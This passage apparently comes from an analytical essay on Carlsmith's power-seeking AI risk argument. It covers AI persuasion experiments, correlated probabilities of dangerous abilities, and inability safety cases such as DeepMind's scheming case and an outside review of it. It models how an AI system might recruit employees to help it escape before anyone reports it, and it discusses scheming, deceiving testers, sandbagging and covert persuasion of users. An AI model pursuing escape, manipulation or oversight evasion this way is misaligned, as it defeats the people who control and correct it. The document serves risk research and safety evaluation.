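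The best evidence for a close link between persuasiveness and general capability comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory. In an experiment reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), models tried to reverse the initial opinions of 8,913 people in discussions of topics such as self-driving cars and nuclear energy. The success rate ranged from 41% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4, and models with higher general capability scores tended to do better. The updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a "strong positive correlation".

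The experiment had no control group, and its models always argued against people's first answers, so some of the successes were probably answers drifting back towards the middle. This inflates the success rates, but it should affect all the models about equally and leave the ranking intact. A bigger problem is that the published results cover only nine models, which had different post-training. Some of the results don't fit a link with scale at all. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had the same success rate as a Llama model with 405 billion, and both did better than GPT-4o.

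When Liu and colleagues had models try to influence how another model voted, more capable models were not more successful. A model with 36 billion parameters succeeded 92% of the time, and the much more capable GPT-5.2 only 65%. This is weak evidence about persuading people, because the researchers found that language models give in to pressure very easily.

Together, these studies suggest that general capability helps with persuasion. They also suggest that predicting how persuasive a model will be requires knowing its post-training and instructions, which a general capability index leaves out.

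### From changed opinions to power

The experiments create unusually good conditions for persuasion. Participants have agreed to take part and have a reason to keep reading, and the researchers have already chosen the subject. Outside an experiment, a chatbot needs an opportunity to raise the subject.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, it covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

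The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to four in ten people in the hidden group, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy.

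Rarity explains only part of the gap. Even among people who encountered the arguments, the estimated effect was just 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark persuades much less than a conversation devoted to the subject. The chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and a company willing to push harder might have had a larger effect. But even with these instructions, people were more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it.

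People may also be harder to persuade when they know what to expect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a short warning before the conversation offered some protection. The effect also fades over time. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested this with openly persuasive conversations.

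For influence over a large population, the important quantity is roughly

share of people reached × effect on each of them

If a campaign could get 5% of voters to have a conversation that moved them by 21 points, the overall result would change by about 1 point. That could decide a close election, but it is far less than taking over a country would require, and rival campaigns could use the same technology.

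But an AI system seeking power might need to persuade only one well-placed person, in which case its average effect on the public would hardly matter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a superhuman persuader could have great influence where a few people hold most of the power, for example by nudging someone's choice between two options towards the one that suits its plan. It could also push for more data centres or weaker regulation of AI.

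Getting caught then becomes the main obstacle. Suppose an AI system asks one employee after another to help it escape. Each agrees with probability *p*, and each one who refuses reports it with probability *q*. If the supply of employees never runs out, the chance that somebody agrees before anybody reports it is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

Suppose a system approaches people one at a time, each person has a 5% chance of agreeing, and each person who refuses has a 20% chance of reporting the attempt. The chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is then about 21%. Doubling the chance of agreement would raise this to 36%, as would roughly halving the chance of a report. A system that is good at judging whom to approach could therefore be more dangerous than one that wins more arguments. None of these experiments measures how well a system chooses whom to approach.

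In written conversations with strangers about policy, AI has probably met the first part of Carlsmith's standard, which is to outperform the best humans. But it hasn't been tested against experienced negotiators or politicians, and it might do worse in speech or against someone the listener already trusts.

The standard also requires that this skill bring significant power, which remains unproven. Carlsmith presumably had in mind persuasion that wins elections or gets a government to change course. The closest experiments so far have involved ratings on a scale and a one-pound coin. The capability premise could come true without persuasion, but counting persuasion towards it today means guessing how far success in these experiments carries over to decisions that people have strong reasons to get right.

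## How splitting the premise changes the risk estimate

Splitting the capability premise into separate abilities often changes the probability people assign to it, even though the premise is no more or less likely to be true. Someone who estimates the whole premise at once might say 65%, while someone who assigns 80% to each of four abilities and multiplies will get 41%. Much of the gap comes from correlation between the abilities, which simple multiplication ignores.

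An ability's marginal probability is the chance that it arrives by some date, whatever happens to the others. The joint probability of several abilities is the chance that they all arrive by then. A conditional probability is the chance that one arrives given that certain others do. The chain rule connects them:

P(all four) = P(first) × P(second | first) × P(third | first two) × P(fourth | first three)

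The vertical line means "given". This rule always holds. Multiplying the four marginal probabilities is a shortcut that gives the right answer if the abilities are independent, meaning that the arrival of some doesn't change the probability of the rest.

### Four abilities at 80% each

Suppose a forecaster thinks that self-location, long-horizon planning, world-model maintenance and persuasion each have an 80% chance of reaching a dangerous level by 2070, and treats all four as required. The probabilities of Carlsmith's other five premises multiply to about 0.079, which gives these totals:

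| How the abilities are related | Chance that all four arrive | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Failures never coincide (the logical minimum) | 20% | 1.6% |
| Independent | 41% | 3.2% |
| Gaussian copula with correlation 0.7 | 62% | 4.9% |
| Perfectly correlated | 80% | 6.3% |

If each of the four abilities has a 0.8 probability of arriving and they are independent, the probability that all four arrive is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If they are perfectly correlated, either all four arrive or none does, so the joint probability is also 0.8.

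If each of the four abilities fails to arrive in 20 of 100 equally likely futures, the chance that all four arrive is lowest when no two fail in the same future. The failures then take up 80 futures, leaving 20 in which all four arrive. But the failure of one ability would then guarantee the success of the other three, which is hard to believe of technologies that depend on the same chips, researchers and funding. Assuming independence gives a more realistic low estimate.

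A copula is a way of combining separate probabilities into a joint one with a chosen amount of correlation. The Gaussian version can be pictured as giving each ability a hidden difficulty:

difficulty = √0.7 × shared part + √0.3 × own part

Each ability's difficulty combines a part shared by all four abilities, which might represent how hard AI progress is in general, and a part specific to that ability. Both parts and the resulting difficulty follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any two difficulties have a correlation of 0.7. An ability arrives in time if its difficulty is below 0.84, which gives each ability an 80% chance of arriving in time.

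If the shared part is 0, each ability has a 94% chance of arriving, and the chance that all four arrive is 77%. If it is 1, meaning AI progress is unusually hard, those chances fall to 50% and 6%. Averaged over every possible value of the shared part, the chance that all four arrive is 62%.

The chain rule gives the same answer. The first ability has an 80% chance, the second has 89% given the first, the third has 92% given the first two, and the last has 94% given the other three. Each success is evidence that AI progress is fairly easy, which makes the next success more likely.

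The correlation of 0.7 is only an example. In the copula, it represents how closely our uncertainty about one ability's arrival is related to our uncertainty about another's. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmark tests in different categories, but that figure shows whether the models that are best at one kind of task are also best at another, so it is not a substitute for the copula's correlation.

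The correlation between ability scores can differ a lot from the correlation between whether those abilities reach dangerous thresholds. Planning and persuasion scores might rise together almost perfectly while nobody knew how much of either a system needs to threaten human control, and the two thresholds might be unrelated. Conversely, a war or a worldwide ban could keep all four abilities from reaching their thresholds even if their scores were unrelated. Gaussian copulas tend to give too little weight to extreme events like these, which affect all the abilities at once.

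### Letting other skills replace persuasion

The calculation above treats persuasion as required, although hacking or research could replace it. If the abilities are independent, the probability should be

planning × world model × self-location × (1 − chance that persuasion, hacking and research all fail to arrive)

If each of the six abilities has an 80% probability and they are independent, the premise has a probability of 0.8³ × (1 − 0.2³), or about 51%, and the total risk is about 4.0%. If all six have a correlation of 0.7 instead, these figures rise to about 66% and 5.2%.

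The correction matters most to someone who doubts that AI will become very persuasive. Suppose they lower the probability of persuasion from 80% to 10%, leave the other three abilities at 80% and assume independence. If all four abilities were required, the joint probability would fall from 41% to 5%. With the correct structure, it falls only from 51% to 49%.

Multiplying also goes wrong when one ability guarantees another. If every system that could plan at a dangerous level also had a good enough world model, as the theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests, the probability of a world model given planning would be 100% instead of 80%. The joint probability would then be 0.8 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.992, or about 63%, and the total risk would be 5.0%. The true conditional probability is probably a bit below 100%, since the theorem's assumptions don't quite fit the real world.

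### When correlation matters

The effect of correlation depends heavily on how likely each ability is. For four required abilities:

| Each ability | Logical minimum | Independent | Correlation 0.7 | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.01% | 2.2% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 6% | 27% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 41% | 62% | 80% |
| 97% | 88% | 89% | 92% | 97% |

If each ability has a 10% probability, the full set is a thousand times as likely under perfect correlation as under independence. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of each ability and still disagree about whether the danger is worth preparing for. If each ability has a 97% probability, the probability of the full set is between 88% and 97% whatever the correlation, because failures are so rare that it matters little whether they coincide.

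The dispute between the joint-arrival and separate-arrival views affects the probability of the capability premise most when the abilities still look unlikely. This effect shrinks as the abilities get closer, though the dispute can still affect the premises that follow.

### The estimate in late 2026

As of late 2026, some of the abilities are much closer to being achieved than others. The following probabilities for the end of 2030 are meant only to illustrate how the calculation works. Readers who interpret the evidence differently can substitute their own.

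| Requirement | Illustrative probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-location | 97% | Frontier models already reason about whether someone is testing them, and a little self-location may be enough |
| Long-horizon planning | 70% | Models finish week-long software tasks but do worse at open-ended work |
| World-model maintenance | 75% | Tests are new and show no clear trend |
| At least one of persuasion, hacking and research | 97% | Any one of them is enough |

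Multiplying these gives 49%. Without any assumption about how they are related, the joint probability could be anywhere from 39% to 70%.

That range narrows because almost all futures with dangerous planning should also have good world-model maintenance. If all of them do, requiring maintenance doesn't lower the joint probability, which is between 64% and 70%. The result then depends mostly on the 70% estimate for planning. Lowering the self-location estimate from 97% to 90% would reduce the joint probability by at most seven percentage points, whereas lowering the planning estimate to 40% would reduce it to 40% or less.

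The same reasoning can be used to check forecasts for consistency. If planning requires maintenance, planning can't be more likely than maintenance. A forecaster who gave planning 85% and maintenance 75% would have to lower the estimate for planning or raise the one for maintenance.

Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, so each requirement could reasonably get a far higher probability than it would for 2030. At 97% each, the joint probability would be between 88% and 97%. Multiplying that by 0.079 gives a total of 7.0% to 7.7%. Splitting the premise therefore makes little difference to an estimate for 2070, but could make a large difference to one for 2030. The 0.079 is for the period up to 2070, so multiplying the 2030 figures by it would be a mistake.

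### Waiting for the last ability

When several abilities are required, the full set arrives on the date of the last one. Suppose that someone's forecast for each of four abilities is a bell curve with a median of 2032 and a standard deviation of four years. If *F*(*t*) is the chance that a given ability has arrived by date *t*, and the abilities are independent, the chance that all four have arrived is

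*F*(*t*)⁴

The probability that all four abilities have arrived by 2032 is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, even though each ability has a 50% chance of having arrived by then. The joint probability reaches 50% when *F*(*t*), the probability for each ability, is 0.84, almost exactly one standard deviation after the 2032 median. The median forecast for the full set is therefore 2036.

With a correlation of 0.7, the delay shrinks from four years to a little over two, and with perfect correlation it disappears. The delay also shrinks if hacking or research can replace persuasion, because only the earliest of those three has to arrive. It is then a little over three years if all six abilities are independent and have the same forecast.

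Whether the delay affects the risk estimate depends on the deadline. By 2035, each ability in the example has a 77% chance of having arrived, but the full set has only a 36% chance if the abilities are independent. By 2070, both figures are practically 100%.

If one ability is clearly the slowest to arrive, correlation matters much less. Suppose three abilities have a median arrival date of 2028 and the fourth a median of 2040, all with a standard deviation of four years. The median date for having all four is almost exactly 2040. A forecaster here should focus on the fourth ability and needn't worry about whether the others arrive in 2027 or 2030.

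These bell curves leave out the possibility that an ability never arrives. If each of four independent abilities had a 5% chance of never arriving, the chance of never having all four would be 19%, however late the deadline.

### The later premises change too

Carlsmith's capability premise covers systems with quite different skills, some more dangerous than others. Changing the forecast for one ability while leaving the other five premises alone can therefore give the wrong total. A better calculation adds up the risk from each possible set:

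total risk = sum over sets of abilities of P(set) × P(catastrophe | set)

Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that AI systems which had already caused a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this is an average of 45% for systems that are also very persuasive and 25% for systems that aren't, and that three-quarters of the dangerous systems are persuasive:

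0.75 × 45% + 0.25 × 25% = 40%

Someone who became sure that persuasion would lag should replace the 40% with 25%, even if hacking kept the capability premise just as likely. The total risk would then fall from 5.1% to 3.2%. Someone who became sure that the systems would be persuasive should use 45%, which would raise the total risk to 5.8%.

Self-location affects whether people detect a problem before deployment. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many dangerous tendencies unless the system deceived its testers. A system that can't recognise a test will find it harder to deceive them, so weak self-location should lower the probability that developers deploy a dangerous system by mistake. Planning affects how much damage the system can do after deployment. One of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that damage would reach a trillion dollars was that the systems might pursue only short-term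 goals or have limited abilities.

The order in which the abilities arrive affects people's chances of correcting problems. If systems become good at hacking before they become good at planning or hiding, they may cause serious but obvious harm, and people would have time to respond. Carlsmith thought such incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, and pointed out that nuclear accidents had reduced the use of nuclear power in countries like the US.

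Nate Soares disagreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so there might be no warning. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. Covid-19 cost about ten trillion dollars, and he predicted that governments still wouldn't end research in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people would cause an extreme worldwide backlash.

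Soares's claim that there would be few warnings is much more convincing if the abilities arrive together. If they arrive separately, the world might spend years with systems that could do enormous damage but couldn't carry out a long plan to take control. People would then have more chances to respond, though they might not use them.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky objects to estimates of this kind in general. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, and Silver's estimate was 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote about it, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's original figures for the last two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

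Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy and described three mistakes that usually cause it:

- People multiply probabilities that aren't properly conditional. A Trump who had won four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August, so his chances in the later stages should have been higher.
- They ignore other ways of reaching the outcome, so they treat optional stages as required.
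- They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so adding more stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

Yudkowsky thought the first mistake was hard to avoid even for people who know about it, because imagining a surprising success changes our minds less than seeing one.

Splitting the capability premise can lead forecasters to make three mistakes. They may treat the abilities as independent, treat persuasion as required, or set the probability of each ability too low. The third mistake is easy to make because 80% sounds cautious, but four abilities at 80% each give the whole premise a probability of only about 41%. If the premise deserves 65%, the four conditional probabilities have to average about 90%.

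The dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* has a more extreme example. Suppose a claim deserves a probability of 90% and someone divides it into 24 parts. If they give each part 95%, the product is only 29%. To reach 90%, they would have to give each part 99.6%, which many people would hesitate to do.

Carlsmith accepted in his report that people may fail to update enough on earlier premises, and that his own estimate was a lower bound because it left out some routes to catastrophe. But he warned that shortening an argument can hide how much it requires. In the three-premise version in his appendix, he gave APS systems a 65% chance of becoming possible, a 35% chance of being hard to align in the relevant way, and a 20% chance of then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to the 5.1% he got from six premises.

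This agreement is only weak evidence that Carlsmith avoided the fallacy, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions. Soares, who was not reassured, argued that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain will drift towards 50% at every step, so their overall estimate for an argument with *n* steps will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Soares's own quick estimates were 77% with three premises and 69% with six, so he got a lower answer from the longer argument even though he was on guard against the fallacy.

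Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many separate things to be true. For example, winning the lottery and then, shortly afterward, being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you is as unlikely as multiplying the probabilities implies. Where one underlying cause drives several premises, he suggested making that cause a premise. In Silver's case, the premise might be that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

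The same method works for the four abilities. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI progress stays fast. If it does, each ability has a 95% chance of arriving by the deadline, and if it doesn't, each has a 35% chance. Each ability's marginal probability is still 80%, because 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80%. But if the abilities are otherwise independent, the chance that all four arrive is

0.75 × 0.95⁴ + 0.25 × 0.35⁴ = 61%

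This is almost the same answer as the copula's, but it is easier to debate. People can disagree about whether AI progress will stay fast, but few have a useful opinion on whether a correlation should be 0.7 or 0.5.

Yudkowsky had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work as a bad example. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. In the discussion that followed, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters had used the method all the time. Someone replying to the 24-part example pointed out that the chain rule of probability is true, so the mistake must lie in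 the probabilities or in the choice of stages.

These replies are right about the method, but they don't show that people can supply good conditional probabilities. For the capability premise, a forecaster might proceed like this:

| Question | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| Will dangerous long-horizon planning arrive by the deadline? | 80% |
| If so, will good enough world-model maintenance? | 90% |
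| If both do, will enough self-location? | 95% |
| If all three do, will at least one of persuasion, hacking and research? | 95% |

The product is 65%, the same as Carlsmith's single estimate. If the forecaster's direct estimate of the whole premise were very different, they would have to find out which was wrong. They might have overlooked a requirement in the direct estimate, or set the conditional probabilities too close to 50%. Making both estimates takes more work, but it can reveal mistakes in either.

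### More than one route to catastrophe

Risk from systems that seek power is only part of the total. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes several other routes, including deliberate misuse, unsafe organisations and competition between developers, and points out that these routes don't all require the same properties. Multiplying properties such as capability, autonomy and persistence into a single risk score would give zero for a system with no autonomy, even though people could still misuse it.

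If two routes have probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance of a catastrophe by at least one of them is

*p* + *q* − P(both)

The corrected calculation puts the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking systems at 4.0%. If, for illustration, the risk of catastrophe from people misusing AI is 3%, the total is 7.0% if the two never occur together and 6.9% if they are independent. It is 4.0% if every future with a catastrophe from misuse also has one from power-seeking systems. The total can't be lower than the larger of the two risks, so a delay in AI planning ability that halved the 4.0% would still leave a total risk of at least 3%.

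*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a formula with two routes:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the probability of transformative AI and *p*₂ is the probability that it takes over. After a takeover, humanity can be lost by one route with probability *p*₃ or, if it escapes that, by a second route with probability *p*₄. It survives only if the AI is well aligned and willing to accept correction. The factor (1 − *p*₃) in the formula avoids counting the same future twice. With illustrative values of 80%, 50%, 30% and 20%, the first route contributes 12% and the second 5.6%, totaling 17.6%.

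Sienicki and Sienicki also separate existential outcomes that follow a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that don't. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance and 30% of such catastrophes lead to permanent loss, that route contributes 3%. People might also lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another, without any single disaster. If that adds another 1%, the total is 4%. An argument that requires a trillion dollars of damage first could leave out the gradual route.

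TFD notes in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes, then adding them up, can make almost anything look likely. Ten separate routes at 5% each add up to 50%, but if the right figure for each is 1%, the total is only 10%. Carlsmith didn't think that routes outside his premises accounted for more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

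There can be several routes to survival too. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four: AI progress stops for technical reasons, people ban dangerous research, powerful systems have goals that leave humanity alone, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that threaten humanity. Doom occurs only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. That probability rises to 66% if each chance is 10%, and falls to 0.01% if each is 90%.

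Soares preferred to ask what survival requires. In an example that he said didn't reflect his own numbers, humanity needs at least 20 more years, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of getting all three is 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all of them. If the chance of surviving in that case were 30%, the overall chance of survival would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 30%, or about 46%, roughly double the original figure. Whether an estimate lists paths to disaster or conditions for safety, it must also include the probability of that outcome when an item on the list is false.

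## Limits on single abilities in safety decisions

AI companies already make decisions that depend on a single ability. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Reaching that level meant Astra needed stronger safeguards, whatever its level in biology or any other area.

In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend) because the model lacked an ability that scheming requires.

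A false alarm about one ability wastes a company's time and money, but wrongly clearing a model because it lacks one ability could lead the company to deploy a dangerous model. Clearing a model on that basis therefore calls for much stronger evidence than raising an alarm.

### How an inability argument works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the system couldn't cause the harm even if it had bad goals:

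- causing the harm requires both A and B;
- the model lacks A, or it lacks B;
- so the model can't cause the harm.

If a model would need several abilities to cause a particular harm, a developer can rule out that harm by showing that the model lacks one of them, without proving that its goals are good. Similarly, a house is safe from a burglar who needs both a key and an alarm code but has only one, whatever his intentions.

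An argument that a system is safe because it lacks an ability works only if the harm requires that ability. For an APS system, the argument could rest on a lack of planning or self-location, but not on a lack of persuasion.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) is an outside review of DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claimed that a model with bad goals would need two abilities to scheme. It would need at least basic situational awareness, which is close to self-location, and it would need to be as good at avoiding human oversight as the most skilled people. DeepMind then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

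DeepMind divided situational awareness into knowing facts about language models and how companies use them, applying those facts to the present situation, and looking for new information about that situation. Nine of its 11 test tasks required the model to notice that it couldn't finish a job without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests.

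How much a failed test shows depends on how often a model that has the ability would fail it. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack situational awareness, and that a model without it would fail the test 95% of the time. If a model with situational awareness would fail only 10% of the time, a failure raises the probability that the model lacks it to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or 90%. If a model with it would fail half the time, perhaps because it gives up early or uses tools badly, a failure raises that probability to only 66%.

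The reviewers compared the evidence in this way but gave no numbers, because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that current models don't reliably do what these tasks require, but only weakly supported the claim that the models lack the situational awareness that would matter in real use.

### Does the harm require situational awareness?

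DeepMind cited expert consensus for this requirement and gave two sources. The reviewers found that the first, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness but doesn't establish how much. The second, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also describes failures that require no situational awareness, such as a model exploiting a badly designed reward.

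A model may not need the ability if somebody supplies the information. An engineer might paste a description of the company's systems into the prompt, or the model might have notes from earlier sessions. DeepMind's tasks mostly took place in a single session, so they would not measure knowledge that builds up over time.

The reviewers also pointed to disasters that involved no scheming. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code. These are good counterexamples to DeepMind's broadest wording, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but they don't refute the narrower claim about scheming. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the reviewers' own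 $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

The requirement is most convincing for deliberate scheming, but even scheming could require only a very low level of the ability. If Carlsmith is right that a model may need little self-locating information to start scheming, a model could fail every configuration-file task and still have enough to scheme.

The reviewers recommended replacing "or" with "and", so that DeepMind would have to show that the model has neither ability. This protects against the possibility that one ability is enough to cause harm. However, the argument would then fail as soon as the model gained either ability, rather than both.

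### A robot maker tries to reuse the argument

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a small team's attempt to adapt DeepMind's safety case for RobotCorp, an invented company that makes robots to work alongside people, for example in car factories. The company's chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

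The argument transferred badly to RobotCorp because DeepMind had made its claim about use inside Google and relied on the oversight there, which a customer doesn't get with the model. RobotCorp also had a much stricter definition of unacceptable harm, which included any loss above $10 million and any death.

The team recorded several objections to the part about situational awareness:

- A system with bad goals might cause harm without it. An agent could, for instance, try one configuration after another without understanding any of them.
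- DeepMind hadn't defined "basic" situational awareness precisely, so testers could choose or interpret tasks to suit the conclusion they wanted.
- Part of the case rested on expert judgement, but the choice of experts might be biased and the models they had evaluated might not represent the frontier.
- A model that recognises a test could change its behaviour.

The objection about unrepresentative models is especially serious for an inability argument. A stronger model probably has any ability that a weaker one has, but the weaker model's lack of an ability is little evidence that the stronger one lacks it too.

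### Two missing abilities

A model found to lack both required abilities seems safer than a model found to lack only one, because the conclusion that it is safe still holds if one of the findings is wrong. If each finding has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%.

But Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind reached both findings by the same method, testing the model on stand-in tasks. Both findings could be wrong if the model deliberately did badly or the testers failed to get its best performance. If half of each finding's 10% chance of error comes from a shared flaw like these, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 5%.

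That is far too high for RobotCorp, which wanted to keep the probability of unacceptable harm over three months below 1 in 10,000. The team allowed 1 in 40,000 for scheming and divided the rest between mistakes and human malice. If the inability argument had a 5% chance of being wrong, the company's other defences would have to keep the risk below 1 in 2,000 in the cases where it was wrong.

A model may also fail both sets of tests for the same reason, such as a general weakness at using tools. An improvement in tool use could then remove both failures.

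The value of a second missing ability therefore depends partly on whether the abilities arrive together. If a model gains situational awareness in 2026 but can't avoid oversight until 2030, the lack of the second ability gives people four more years. If one general improvement brings both, people get almost no extra time.

The RobotCorp team kept the inability argument as one of three supports, alongside physical limits on the robots and checks on the code, but expected to remove it from any later version. The team also changed the chief executive's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on safeguards. The exercise used an imaginary company, and the team hadn't gathered evidence that the new safeguards would work, so it shows where the inability argument fails but not that the replacement is adequate.

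### Why the argument expires

DeepMind intended its safety case to cover the model's immediate successors, if they were released within four months. The outside reviewers objected that DeepMind hadn't tied this limit to anything measurable. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a model's time horizon would slightly more than double in that time. Nobody has a comparable figure for situational awareness, so it is hard to say whether four months is a safe limit.

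Developers also want their models to have situational awareness. An agent is more useful if it understands which system it is working in, what it has permission to do and why something has stopped working. An inability argument that relies on a model lacking situational awareness therefore holds only while the developer's attempts to develop that ability fail.

The ability can also improve without a new model. A longer memory or more tools may let an agent discover facts that it couldn't find during testing. RobotCorp's safety case therefore requires new checks whenever the model, the software around it or its permissions change, even within the three months that the case covers.

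Frontier models now reason about whether someone is testing them, so it has become hard to argue that they lack basic situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working for the most capable systems. They cited a 2026 incident involving an OpenAI agent and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that the relevant abilities had already appeared.

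A developer can instead argue that safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to cause harm (a control argument), or that the model wouldn't try (an alignment argument). Barrett and colleagues knew of no alignment-based safety case that a customer like RobotCorp could use. Companies that buy a model therefore have to design and test their own controls.

Arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability may still work for weaker models, or for abilities that lag behind others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims that could support deploying a model with bad goals. For a frontier model, such a claim would have to rely on the model's weakness at open-ended projects, since models can now finish software tasks that take people a week. I expect that weakness to be a poor basis for a long-lasting safety case, because developers are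 working to fix it.

### How companies divide capability

Companies also have to decide which abilities deserve their own tests and thresholds. OpenAI originally tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In April 2025, it reduced its tracked categories to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI now tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It split model autonomy into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and the ability to survive and replicate without human help. Of these, it tracks only self-improvement and treats the other two as research categories, because it thought the threats they pose were not yet well enough understood. It also noted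 that self-improvement needed different tests, which is a practical reason to forecast it separately.

OpenAI wrote that it stopped tracking persuasion because the risks didn't meet its criteria and many of them needed society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle these risks through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Models were still improving at persuasion. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category.

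OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion failed to meet, though it pointed to its definition of severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi thought the only technical explanation was the rule that harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. He objected that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo once it started.

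The persuasion experiments give each side some support. Most of the effect on people's opinions faded within months, which suggests that this kind of harm can be remedied. But if a model persuades an engineer to give it access to a server, the damage may last even if the engineer changes their mind the next day. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes deceiving people when a plan requires it, so the company hasn't entirely ignored this danger.

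Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that people could misuse a highly manipulative model to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. OpenAI was also worried about misuse but thought that tests before release were the wrong way to address it, so the two companies' decisions are less contradictory than they look.

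In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back into its published policies with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than in the Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI set no risk levels for manipulation. It called its approach exploratory and still preferred monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

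OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, so the new document didn't replace it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August, OpenAI was rewriting the older framework as well.

OpenAI's two documents treat the four abilities quite differently:

| Ability | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
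|---|---|---|
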